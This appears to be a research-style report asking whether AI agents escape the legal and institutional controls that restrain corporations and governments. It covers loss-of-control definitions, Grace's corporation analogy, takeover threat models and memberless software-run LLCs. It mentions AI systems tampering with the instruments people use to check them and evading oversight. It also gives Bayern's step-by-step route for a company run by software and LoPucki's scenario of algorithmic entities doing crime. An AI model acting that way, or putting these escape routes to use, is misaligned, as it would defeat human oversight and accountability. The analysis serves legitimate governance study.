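# Do AI agents pose control risks that human institutions do not, and are existing tools enough?

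## The question, and what control of powerful institutions depends on

Human institutions, such as large companies and national governments, are organisations that act as a unit but work through people. They are far more powerful than most people. They can hire thousands of specialists, hold property on several continents and outlive their founders, and no single person controls everything they do. They sometimes do great harm, but law, markets and politics keep most of them in check. AI agents are newer. They are software systems, built on an AI model, that pursue a goal over many steps and act on other systems without a person approving each step. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI agents could escape control in ways that companies and states cannot, and about whether the tools that restrain institutions already cover them.

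Corporations already pursue goals with resources no individual can match, so it is unclear what control risks AI agents would add. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) asked whether the usual argument that AI threatens humanity's survival (an existential risk, or "x-risk") would also apply to corporations. Others point to the incidents of 2026, when AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations.

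### What an AI agent is

Developers make an agent out of a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text. According to Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, they add a planning method the model uses to break a large task into smaller ones, a memory held in outside storage, and tools that let it query a search engine, read a company's files or send a payment. A chatbot can suggest a holiday itinerary, while an agent with the right tools can book the flights.

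*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which the AI company Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what the staff wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers of speciality drinks and adjusted the stock to demand, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts when employees asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. At one point it offered to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When told that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team. A later version, with a second AI agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. In the first trial, Anthropic was both the system's developer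 (the company that builds it) and its deployer (whoever puts it to use).

An AI agent is an agent without biological components. This matters here because it means that no humans are among its parts. A company, by contrast, needs a bookkeeper to falsify its accounts, and the bookkeeper might object, tire, leak the ledger to a newspaper or go to jail. People outside the AI agent are still involved, including the developer's engineers, the deployer, the users and the data centre's operators, and much of the disagreement is about how far controlling these people amounts to controlling the agent.

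### Loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that a criminal directs is dangerous, but it doesn't meet this definition because somebody controls it. Nor does an agent that nobody directs but that a technician can switch off, because control is lost only temporarily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) contains nearly the same definition, but requires "no clear path to regaining control" instead of extreme cost or impossibility.

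*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which control is lost once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Claude's month running the vending machine comes close to meeting it. The paper also describes three degrees of severity. In a deviation, the harm is slight and easy to interrupt. In bounded loss of control, the harm is severe but people can still interrupt it. In strict loss of control, it is severe and persists. Fines and damages may deal well enough with a run of deviations, because a court can act afterwards, but a court can do much less about an agent that nobody can stop. From here on, this report uses "loss of control" in the stricter sense that Bengio and colleagues give it.

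People can also lose control without any misbehaviour by the software. In passive loss of control, they rely on AI systems for so many decisions that they can no longer steer the result. In active loss of control, the systems act to get round oversight or disable it. According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss requires abilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them in that way, and a deployment that gives the system the access and permissions to do so. The propensity might come from a person's instructions, but the more common worry is that the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals or uses means that the developer or user did not intend.

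Misalignment and loss of control are separate. Uuk and colleagues point out that a misaligned system may remain under control if the safety measures around it are good enough. Institutions, too, are often misaligned but under control. For example, the law can restrict how a tobacco company advertises even if the company does not share its customers' interest in their health.

Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They reported that some experts think human extinction is plausible, while others expect that the abilities will never arrive or that monitoring will catch the danger. In October, Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly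 plausible". That phrase describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. None of the studies scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They also covered only systems available up to mid-2025, so the judgment is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### The principal-agent problem

Institutions and AI agents share a difficulty that economists have studied for decades. In a principal-agent problem one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may know more than the principal or want something else. ("Agent" in this sense means whoever carries out the task, human or not.)

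A shop owner hiring a manager knows less about an applicant's competence than the applicant does. After the hiring, the owner sees the month's takings but cannot tell whether a bad month came from the weather, idleness or theft. Kolt groups the usual remedies as incentive design, monitoring and enforcement. For the shop owner, these might be a share of the profits for the manager, a surprise stocktake, and dismissal or a lawsuit. Each takes money or effort, and none is complete, since watching every sale would defeat the purpose of hiring a manager. Shareholders have the same problem with directors, as do voters with ministers.

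The gap in information remains when an AI agent replaces the manager, because the owner may have little idea what the agent can do in a new setting. Kolt argues that the remedies work less well for AI agents. A share of the profits motivates someone who wants money, but the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey have observed that "robots don't necessarily care about money". Human monitors struggle to keep up with software that works faster than they do, and it is unclear how anyone would penalize it. Often the problem is competence rather than motive, as with Claude, which had nothing to gain by selling the metal cubes at a loss.

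An operator can record and inspect what goes on inside software, which might help the owner. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) considers the objection that better technology will close the information gap by letting AI systems fully observe the agents working under them. It replies that constant monitoring is expensive, and that an agent may hold information in internal representations that an observer cannot interpret, so access to them would not reliably reveal the agent's goals. Neither point clearly distinguishes AI agents from people, since stocktakes also cost money and an owner cannot read a manager's mind.

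### Two questions and four positions

The first question is whether AI agents pose a different kind of risk from powerful institutions. The second is whether existing tools, the legal, corporate and regulatory means societies use to restrain people and organisations, are enough to contain that risk.

Knowing whether AI agents pose distinct control risks does not settle whether existing tools are enough, or vice versa, so four combinations of answers are possible. A court can jail a company director but not an AI agent. It may still be able to act against the agent's developer, however, so this difference alone does not prove that existing tools are inadequate. If a company easily affords a fine and carries on as before, that is evidence that the fine is a weak tool, but not evidence about AI.

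| | Existing tools are enough | Existing tools are not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **The risk is not distinct** | AI agents are one more kind of powerful actor, and courts and regulators can apply the law they have, with adjustments. | The tools already fail against corporations, and AI agents will pass through the same gaps. |
| **The risk is distinct** | AI agents differ from institutions, but the tools still reach the people who build and run them. | The tools work through people, an AI agent has none among its parts, and control needs something new. |

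Authors fit these boxes only roughly. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of recent legal scholarship, covers the work of Maarten Herbosch, who belongs near the top left. Herbosch thinks lawyers exaggerate how disruptive AI is, and would treat flawed training data as a manufacturing defect under ordinary product liability law. Deven Desai and Mark Riedl are closer to the bottom left. They hold that the technical links between AI agents and developers already constrain the agents, arguably more strongly than law constrains human agents, though the restraint they have in mind is as much engineering as law.

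Kolt belongs at the bottom right, as do Gardhouse and colleagues, who write about the European Union's AI Act. They argue that the Act's drafters tacitly assumed that an AI system has clear boundaries at deployment, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides clearly among human roles. An agent that adapts and acts on its own fits none of these assumptions well.

The top-right position is easy to overlook. Anyone who cites corporations as proof that society can handle powerful agents assumes that society handles corporations.

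### The tools, and five conditions they rest on

The main existing tools are older than AI, and most people have met several of them.

- Liability makes those who wrongfully cause harm pay for it, and vicarious liability passes the bill to another party, usually an employer, on whose behalf the wrongdoer acted.
- Criminal law lets the state fine organisations, and fine or imprison people, for conduct that it forbids.
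- Licensing keeps anyone without permission out of an activity, and a regulator can withdraw the permission.
- Audit is a formal check, by insiders or an independent third party, on whether an organisation keeps to its rules.
- Boards of directors appoint, question and dismiss the executives who run a company.
- Contracts let parties fix terms in advance and go to court over a breach.

These tools can work on a company because it is a legal person, meaning it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A nonhuman legal person acts through human officeholders, such as directors and trustees, whom a court can summon.

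Each tool works only under certain conditions. This report uses the five conditions of control below to compare cases as different as a trading program and a government ministry. They do not come from any statute or established theory.

1. There is a person who answers. In a company this is a director or employee whom a court can reach, or an owner who pays. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) contains the claim that the ultimate principal behind an AI agent is always a human, who may be liable for what the agent does. The Regulatory Review sets out the difficulty: the law of civil wrongs traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and the harm, and agents can produce results that nobody programmed or anticipated.

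2. A sanction works. Fines, dismissal and prison deter people who mind them. Grace remarks that even very ill-meaning humans mostly do nothing too objectionable, because it is not in their interests, and adds that incentives could probably hold a smaller range of values in line among more capable creatures. Engineers might build a program to care about its own money. The philosopher Matthew Oliver, whom Kolt quotes, objects that this would create the very conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to solve.

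3. Insiders can refuse or report. A large fraud or an unlawful war needs many hands, and each pair belongs to somebody with a conscience, a pension and a telephone. Software can raise an alarm as well, as Claude did with its message to the security team, though on that occasion there was no emergency to report.

4. There is time to respond. Courts, auditors and legislatures take months or years, which is tolerable when the wrongdoing moves at the pace of meetings. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, in a passage that Kolt reprints, warned of machines whose action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene" before it is complete.

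5. Somebody has a means of stopping the agent. A judge can freeze a company's accounts, a regulator can revoke its licence, and its staff can stop coming to work. For software the obvious means is an off switch, which helps only if someone knows what is running, where, and who has the authority to halt it. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain, also quoted by Kolt, compares forgotten AI agents to space junk. An agent may also have set up further agents, which keep running after it stops.

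The list is biased against AI agents because the tools were developed around people. An agent will look deficient wherever a person is missing, even if something else does that person's work. For example, an engineer can read an agent's logs or run the same system again in a closed test environment, but a board can't do that with a chief executive. A missing condition therefore counts against control only where nothing else replaced it.

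## The business corporation as a test of the argument for AI risk

Corporations pursue profit, which is not the same as human welfare, yet none has taken over the world. Anyone who argues that capable, goal-seeking AI systems will cause a catastrophe therefore has to explain why corporations with the same traits have not caused one.

### Putting "corporation" for "AI system"

Grace makes this challenge precise by writing out the usual argument for AI catastrophe and then applying it to corporations instead. The original argument has three premises about superhuman AI systems, which she defines as somewhat more capable than the most capable human.

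1. If people build superhuman AI systems, any given one will probably be goal-directed, meaning that it acts so as to bring about some outcome. Such systems are useful, so companies will pay for them, and training may also produce them by accident. There may be a further pressure towards coherence, since an agent whose preferences conflict can do better, by its own standards, if it makes them consistent.

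2. The outcomes these systems aim at will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. Almost any goal gives a very capable agent a reason to gather resources and control. Some goals, such as maximizing a company's revenue, are useful for a while and disastrous later. Even if people agreed on a good goal, nobody knows how to give an AI system exactly that goal.

3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will probably be very bad. They might destroy humanity quickly, or they might accumulate power until humans no longer control what happens.

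The argument for AI risk can also be applied to corporations. Corporations are goal-directed, because goal-directed firms tend to make more money. Their goals differ from humanity's, and a company that maximizes revenue might serve its customers well for years before it has enough influence to pursue revenue at everyone else's expense. Corporations also have more resources than individuals and, in some respects, more intelligence. The argument therefore seems to imply that corporations will take control of the future and ruin it. Grace accepts that this reasoning points to real problems with corporations, but people don't generally think those problems will end humanity.

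A couple of the supporting reasons don't apply to corporations because they concern machine learning, in which developers train a system on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Grace thinks these reasons aren't integral to the argument, but one of them may be. Part of the case for the second premise is that training can leave a system with goals nobody chose, and those goals could be almost anything. A corporation gets its goals from founders, owners and managers, so they stay within the range of things people want. The corporate version of the premise is weaker in this respect.

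This defense of the AI argument relies on a disputed claim about training. Grace points out that AI systems often learn from examples very accurately. Programs that learned from photographs of faces, for example, hardly ever draw a face without a nose. Her critics answer that drawing a typical face is an easy case. If people reward a system for results that look good to them, it may learn to make bad results look good, for instance by tampering with the instruments they use to check.

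Grace suggests three differences between corporations and AI systems that might explain why corporations have not destroyed the world. Corporations are made of humans, who can rein them in to some extent, and they may not be smart enough or coherent enough. She argues that anyone who relies on one of these differences should write it into the argument for AI risk, so that the argument applies to AI systems and not to corporations. Grace considers existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

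### Corporations are made of humans

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, compares corporations with a paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI is tasked with making paperclips and eventually decides that humans are in the way. Tobacco companies have done enormous harm, but their staff are people, who might balk at a plan to turn them into paperclips. A board of directors would have to reach a very strange position before approving such a plan.

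The people in a corporation also help prevent less exotic plans. If a chief executive had a rival murdered, much of the profit would go to shareholders, while the executive and any accomplices would risk prison. Arbital notes that the law and public opinion directly affect the personal interests of directors and managers, so an executive may turn down a profitable crime out of fear for himself. In terms of the conditions of control, a person can be held responsible, the threat of punishment works on that person, and accomplices can refuse to help or report the plan.

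This protection is uneven, because people mainly refuse to do things they themselves mind. An employee who would never help poison her own town may be quite willing to sell cigarettes to strangers. The people in a corporation therefore limit the harm it does without preventing harm in general, and the limit is firmest for harms that would fall on them and their families. Human extinction is the clearest example. Corporations have not caused it, but they depend on people who would have died too. This part of their record therefore gives the least reassurance about AI, even though it looks the most impressive.

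Today's institutions are much more powerful than today's AI systems, so comparing the two may also be misleading. A fairer comparison gives both the same powers. The United States Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates for the world's largest economy, has a mandate to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. It makes mistakes, but it pursues the mandate within the law, and nobody expects it to end unemployment by killing unemployed people. If engineers built an AI system with the Fed's powers that followed its instructions as reliably, many AI researchers would consider the control problem solved. On this view, institutions are far easier to control than equally powerful AI systems would be.

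The comparison sets a useful standard, but it is weak evidence because it is between a real institution and an imagined machine. Someone who expects AI systems to learn human goals fairly well will imagine a better-behaved machine. Engineers can also test copies of a system and adjust its internal settings, which nobody can do to a committee of central bankers.

### Corporations may not be smart enough

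Corporations are superhuman at some tasks. Arbital observes that the best airliner Boeing can design is probably far better than the best that any one Boeing engineer could design. This is possible because specialists can work separately on the wings, engines and electronics. Some tasks, such as playing the board game Go, can't be divided this way. A company the size of Microsoft that set out to win at Go in 2010 could have found the strongest player on its staff, but it would not have played far above that person's level. Similarly, Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world in a game of chess played over the internet.

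Hiring more people does little to improve a company's best performance on a task that can't be divided. Suppose that ability at the task follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that the company hires people at random and gives the job to the best of them. About one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average, one in 32,000 is more than four above, and one in 3.5 million is more than five above. The company would therefore have to hire many times more people to gain each additional standard deviation.

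If Φ(z) is the share of people who fall below a level z, the chance that nobody in a staff of n exceeds that level is Φ(z) raised to the power n. It follows that, on average, the best of 1,000 people is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100,000 is about 4.4 above. A hundredfold increase in staff therefore raises peak ability by a little over one standard deviation. Hiring all eight billion people alive would raise it only to about 6.4 above the mean.

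Hiring more staff doesn't make anyone think faster. A project might involve 1,000 hours of work, 100 of which must happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before. One person would need 1,000 hours, a hundred people would need at least 109, and ten thousand would still need slightly more than 100. Software that ran ten times as fast as a person could finish the sequential part in ten hours. Speed matters for control because a company that reacts no faster than its managers gives regulators, who are also people, a chance to keep up. Arbital lists the ability to act faster than humans or corporations can respond among the main ways a paperclip maximizer might differ from a company.

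The calculation assumes that companies hire at random and can reliably identify their best person, and neither is true. A company that recruits only excellent people is in effect choosing from a larger crowd, though, so the same slow growth applies. If companies identify their best person with a test that correlates with real ability at 0.5, both figures halve, to 1.6 and 2.2. However, a single standard deviation may be worth a great deal in fields where slightly better work wins the whole market, and extreme talent may be more common than a bell curve predicts. More importantly, the calculation covers only people. It shows that corporations have trouble rising far above their best member, but it doesn't estimate how far above that member an AI system might rise.

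A large advantage in intelligence may not bring control either. Grace notes that elephants don't rule gnats, and that people with an IQ of 130 earn only very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty all help people gain power, and AI systems may have little of these. Grace anticipates the objection that humans are too alike for the income figures to be useful evidence. She replies that humans differ considerably, since the gap between mediocre and excellent chess players is large even compared with the gap between mediocre play and random moves. But humans all think at similar speeds and can't copy themselves, so their salaries are poor evidence about an agent that can think much faster and copy itself.

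Another reply to Grace is that even if the first AI system to surpass a human could not overpower everyone, developers will keep building more capable systems until some could. On this view, corporations cannot keep improving in the same way because they draw on a limited number of people, who have difficulty coordinating. This seems right about corporations, but the level of ability needed to overpower everyone will rise too. A soldier with a modern rifle could have routed a medieval village, but no soldier today can conquer a country alone, because other people have rifles too. The main question is whether defences will improve as quickly as AI systems do, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, and the history of corporations provides little evidence about that.

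### Corporations may not be coherent enough

A coherent agent has consistent preferences and acts on them whenever it can. Corporations fall well short of this standard. According to Arbital, they are usually worse at strategy than their smartest employee, and often seem worse than their own chief executive. Some act as though they are determined to survive, and others as though their managers are lazy. Very few have set up internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, perhaps because the forecasts tend to embarrass overconfident managers.

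However, incoherence only separates corporations from AI agents if AI agents are more coherent, and Grace gives reasons to doubt that they will be. Pursuing a goal with perfect consistency takes more computation than any physical system can perform, so every real agent is somewhat inconsistent. She imagines a machine that keeps a house tidy using a huge number of reflexes, such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would work reliably, but it would not look for strange new ways of tidying or redesign itself to tidy more single-mindedly. Customers might prefer such a machine, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

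Reflexes would probably be enough for housework, but not for the goals that people most want help with, such as curing a disease that no laboratory has been able to cure, because those goals require methods that nobody has thought of. A system able to find such methods could also find harmful ones. There will be a market for both kinds of system, so Grace's point shows only that some useful AI agents may lack the coherence that the argument for catastrophe assumes.

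Coordination between agents may matter more than the consistency of any one of them. To do something monstrous, a corporation would have to persuade thousands of people with different interests, any of whom might go to the police. Similarly, military coups often fail because an officer willing to betray the government may also betray the plotters. Arbital suggests that a paperclip maximizer could avoid this difficulty by running perfectly cooperative copies of itself. Perfect cooperation is an assumption, and copies with different instructions might well work against each other. Still, an employer cannot copy a worker the way an operator can start a thousand copies of one system.

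### Corporations as proof that control already fails

Several writers accept that corporations resemble AI systems and conclude that the trouble has already arrived. Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017) reports that the science fiction writer Charlie Stross regards corporations as "slow AIs", which show what happens when people build machines to pursue one kind of growth above every moral consideration. Chiang (2017), also a science fiction writer, argues in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* that technology executives fear an AI that will stop at nothing because they run companies that stop at nothing. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* (2017) quotes him as saying that they have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

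Even if Chiang is right about the executives, they could still be right about AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) makes this point with a comparison to nuclear fusion. A fusion power plant would work much like a star, but nobody infers that stars are the real fusion power plants and that engineers will never build one. If corporations and AI systems do work alike, the harm corporations do is a reason to worry more about AI. Arbital's article adds that people who call corporations "the real danger" are changing the subject unless they first show that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely.

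In *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*, the publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) uses the analogy to explain how control fails. He points out that human executives and boards are supposed to restrain corporations, and often try to. But companies pay these people partly in share options, so they gain from the pursuit of profit they are supposed to restrain. As he puts it, the humans have the same reward function as the machine. Attempts to add environmental and social goals have had limited effect while profit remains the overriding goal.

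O'Reilly's main example is Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive and successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings they planned to give doctors. His account of share options does not fit Purdue especially well, since the Sackler family owned it privately. But the more general point, that owners and managers who profit from a harm can't be relied on to stop it, still holds. Purdue had people who could be held accountable, but its insiders did not stop the harm, and the sanctions came after most of the damage was done, too late for many victims.

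This is good evidence against the view that existing tools work well on corporations, but weaker evidence for the kind of catastrophe in Grace's argument. The opioid epidemic was severe, but courts could still hold Purdue accountable, and nobody had to fight the company for control of the future. O'Reilly's remedies are correspondingly ordinary. He wants developers to register powerful AI models, as companies must register, and to undergo regular audits and make regular disclosures. He also wants rules that adapt quickly, because bank regulators were slow to respond to the rise of mortgage-backed derivatives before the financial crisis.

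### Governments as the fairer comparison

The governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any company, and if the worry is about very powerful agents, it makes sense to look at the most powerful ones. Governments have a worse record than corporations. They have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. In the twentieth century, some governments killed millions of their own subjects, and officials and soldiers carried out the orders.

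Corporations may seem safe partly because governments control them. No modern state would let an oil company keep nuclear missiles. But Britain let the East India Company keep an army, which the company used to conquer much of India. The good behaviour of today's corporations is therefore not evidence of how powerful organisations would behave without government control.

The history of governments weakens the case that an institution's human members are a reliable safeguard, because governments have sometimes found the many people needed to carry out an atrocity. But it does not fully support the argument for AI catastrophe either, since no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Rival states, rebellions, elections and the deaths of dictators have all helped to end bad regimes. It is uncertain whether AI agents would face similar limits, and unlike dictators, they might not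 die.

### Borrowing from the way people govern corporations

If corporations and AI systems are alike, methods for controlling one might also work on the other. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* gives this idea a philosophical basis. In his account, an intentional agent represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on both. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to fetch it meets this definition, and so does a company that expects demand to rise, wants a profit and builds a factory. List argues that this description is literal, because economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents. He even suggests that organisations are a special case of artificial intelligence, one that runs on people instead of electronics.

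Corporations and AI agents can both produce what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which an agent does something for which a normal person would be responsible, but the agent doesn't count as responsible and no one else is fully responsible either. Almost 200 people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel in 1987. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the legal process that followed held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. An AI system could leave a similar gap if it caused harm even though its designers, owners and operators had all been reasonably careful.

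List doubts that unpredictability alone excuses the manufacturers of a learning machine from responsibility for its behaviour, although some authors say it does. He thinks operators who knowingly direct a system, owners and regulators who authorize it, and designers who create it can each bear responsibility for their part, but that their shares need not add up to all of the responsibility. For companies, the usual answer is to hold the company itself responsible as well, and to target its assets or operating permits.

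List also argues that the parallel is limited because people make up a corporation but only create an AI system, much as parents create a child. A corporation cannot act unless some of its members act, but an AI system can run for a long time with little or no human input. This is another form of Grace's "made of humans" difference.

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent, which involves reasoning about what it ought to do, or if some arrangement transfers liability to another party. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on his paper, objects that the moral requirement is too onerous, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also objects that transferring liability plausibly fills a gap in responsibility only where there are independent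 grounds for holding a group responsible. The second objection has philosophical force but matters less for control, because an insurer or manufacturer that has agreed to pay for accidents has a motive to prevent them, whether or not anyone deserves the blame.

Weitzel argues in *AI Governance as Corporate Governance* (2024) that corporate law has studied the alignment problem for a century under other names. Corporate theorists study agency costs, the losses that principal-agent problems cause, and debate the purpose of the corporation, much as AI researchers ask whether a system does what its user wants and whether it serves society. Weitzel also tried out a remedy borrowed from corporations, a governance structure with several tiers, such as shareholders who elect a board that supervises the executives. He reports that AI systems with several tiers were easier to control and performed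 better than single agents, but that the method needs adapting.

A test like this is stronger evidence than an analogy, but it can't show how well the structure would control a highly capable system trying to evade it. The vending-machine business with an AI "CEO" also had two tiers, and it still gave away a PlayStation. Tiers help in a company partly because the people in each tier differ. A director may dislike the chief executive, have a reputation to protect, or notice something the executive missed. If every tier runs on the same AI model, the supervisor may make the same mistakes as the system below it.

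Other parts of corporate governance depend on self-interest, and Kolt's doubts about incentives apply to them. As CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes the problem, an AI agent may follow its instructions literally but miss their purpose, which a bonus would not correct. Separate approvals, spending limits and audits look more promising because they restrict what an agent can do, whatever its motives.

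Corporate governance, Weitzel's field, has a hundred years of experience to offer, but much of it is experience of failure, and the field has not solved its own version of the problem either. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) covers an article by the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita on companies that try to put a social purpose above profit, as OpenAI did in its original charter. Such companies tend toward what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift", in which profit gradually takes priority. Tallarita thinks a design that fully prevents this may be possible, but says no corporate planner has yet come up with one.

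### Which steps survive

Grace's substitution defeats the argument for AI catastrophe in the short form she gives. Corporations show that an agent can pursue goals that differ from ours and outperform any individual at important tasks without taking over the world. The argument needs at least one more premise, about something AI agents have that corporations lack.

Of the candidates, only the absence of human parts is already true of every AI agent. It removes a restraint on corporations, which must find people willing to do the work, but it does not show that AI agents will do anything terrible. Superior intelligence and speed would make the argument much stronger, as would large numbers of closely coordinated copies. The argument's strength depends on how capable AI systems become and how well people defend themselves, and facts about corporations can't settle either question.

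The substitution also doesn't show that society will manage AI agents just because it has managed companies. Society has managed companies imperfectly, by putting pressure on the people inside them and by keeping governments above them. The comparison is therefore more reassuring about AI agents that still depend on human staff at each important step than about those that don't.

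## Organisations run by software with no human officers

Companies depend on people in law as well as in practice. In an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, Shruti Rajagopalan traces this reliance on human officeholders to Roman law. But a company's legal form is separate from its staff, and a lawyer might be able to keep the form without the people. The company could then own a building and sue its tenants without any person directing it.

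### A company with no members

A limited liability company (LLC) is a common American form of business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts. A private contract, called the operating agreement, sets out who makes the company's decisions. State laws allow almost any terms in this contract, including one that gives those decisions to a computer program. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the legal scholar Bayern proposed using this freedom to create an LLC with no members. Bayern's *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) sets out the method in four steps.

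1. A founder files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the program runs on and any intellectual property in it.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC now has no members, but the agreement still requires it to follow the program. If the program calls for renting a server, the LLC rents one. The program can therefore use the LLC's legal rights without having any of its own.

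The program could be simple, such as one that brokers cloud storage or holds a buyer's money until the seller delivers. But it would need a way to hire a lawyer, because a court can enter a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit. Bayern suggests that, before leaving, the founder could retain a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company in court.

A company run by software with no human officers has no officeholder who answers for it and no insiders who can refuse orders or report wrongdoing. Regulators can still ban some of its activities, creditors can sue it, and the state can dissolve it. The public filing that creates an LLC typically names a registered agent, who accepts legal papers on the company's behalf.

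### Whether courts would allow it

The lawyer Matthew Scherer thinks courts would not tolerate a company with no members. According to Bayern, Scherer argues that a company stops being an LLC when its last member leaves, because New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Scherer also argues that legislators never meant to let software run companies, and that judges would stop this as they stop other technical abuses of statutes.

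Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same statute describes situations where an LLC without members does not dissolve. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members. A model statute that several states have followed gives a memberless LLC 90 days before it must dissolve, but Bayern reads this as a default that the operating agreement can change. Even dissolution would not end the company at once, because settling its affairs can take years.

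These provisions mainly serve lawyers who keep ready-made companies until a client needs one, so Scherer is probably right about what legislators intended, but a judge might still hesitate to act on that intent. Bayern imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours learn who owns it and go to court. It isn't clear what wrong they have suffered, or who should get the house if the judge dissolves the company. If the company had been selling an online service, it might have completed millions of transactions before anyone objected.

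Founders could also get much the same result without a memberless company. A founder could make two LLCs members of each other and then leave both, so that each LLC's only member is the other. Alternatively, a founder could pay 1,000 strangers a small sum to become members of a company, under an agreement that nothing can change unless 990 of them consent. The founder would then pay 20 of them a little more to promise to vote no, which leaves the other 980 too few to change anything.

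A law requiring every LLC to have a human member would achieve little, because that member might have no real power over the company. Lawmakers would have to require a human with real power, and then check that the person had it. Checking would be difficult because founders don't usually have to file operating agreements with the state. A dishonest founder could also invent a member.

A founder needs only one state to permit a company run by software with no human officers, because American courts generally leave a company's internal governance to the law of the state where it was formed. If one state repealed the statutes that allow such companies, founders would form them in another, but Congress could act for the whole country. In a post on Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) concluded that only "a fundamental overhaul of business law" could prevent autonomous entities. That seems too strong,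 since he accepts elsewhere that legislatures could repeal the relevant statutes.

### LoPucki's warning

In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. An "algorithmic entity" is a legal entity with no human controllers. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, because their advantage over companies run by people is greatest there. They have no bodies, so they are harder to catch and "impossible to punish", and they can copy themselves and sacrifice the copies. Such an entity could match hired killers with customers and launder its fees through layers of shell companies.

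The legal entity gives the program an identity. Suppliers and banks deal with the company and may never learn that a program runs it. The program can also use its company to form more companies and put other programs in charge of them.

LoPucki blames four features of corporate law. Algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most kinds of legal entity in most countries. Entities can move quickly from one country's or state's rules to another's. Governments, particularly in the United States, often don't know who controls the companies they register. Finally, states compete to register companies, so a state that banned algorithmic control would lose business to states that allowed it.

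Most of these weaknesses already help human criminals, as LoPucki acknowledges. Money launderers, for example, have used anonymous companies for decades. If an algorithm were in control, police would have no boss to arrest or persuade to inform on others. But the killers and customers in LoPucki's example are still people, and any of them might talk to the police.

"Impossible to punish" is also too strong, because an algorithmic entity needs money to operate and a court can seize it. Seizure would disable a simple program but not deter it, since the program would carry on as before until the account was empty. LoPucki also relied on a belief, common among commentators at the time, that software as sophisticated as the champion chess and Go programs could run profitable businesses. Claude's first month with the vending machine suggests that this belief was premature in 2018, although the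 later version did much better.

### Ooki DAO

Two American disputes have tested the law on software that nobody obviously runs. Both involve Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared record that many computers keep so that no single operator controls it. People can store programs called smart contracts on Ethereum, and anyone can use them by sending a transaction. These programs need not be contracts in the legal sense.

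From 2019 the company bZeroX ran a trading service built from smart contracts. Customers put up collateral and used borrowed money to bet on whether cryptocurrencies would rise or fall. The company held administrator keys that let it update the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose token holders vote on how to run a piece of software. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. The service kept operating and collecting fees as before.

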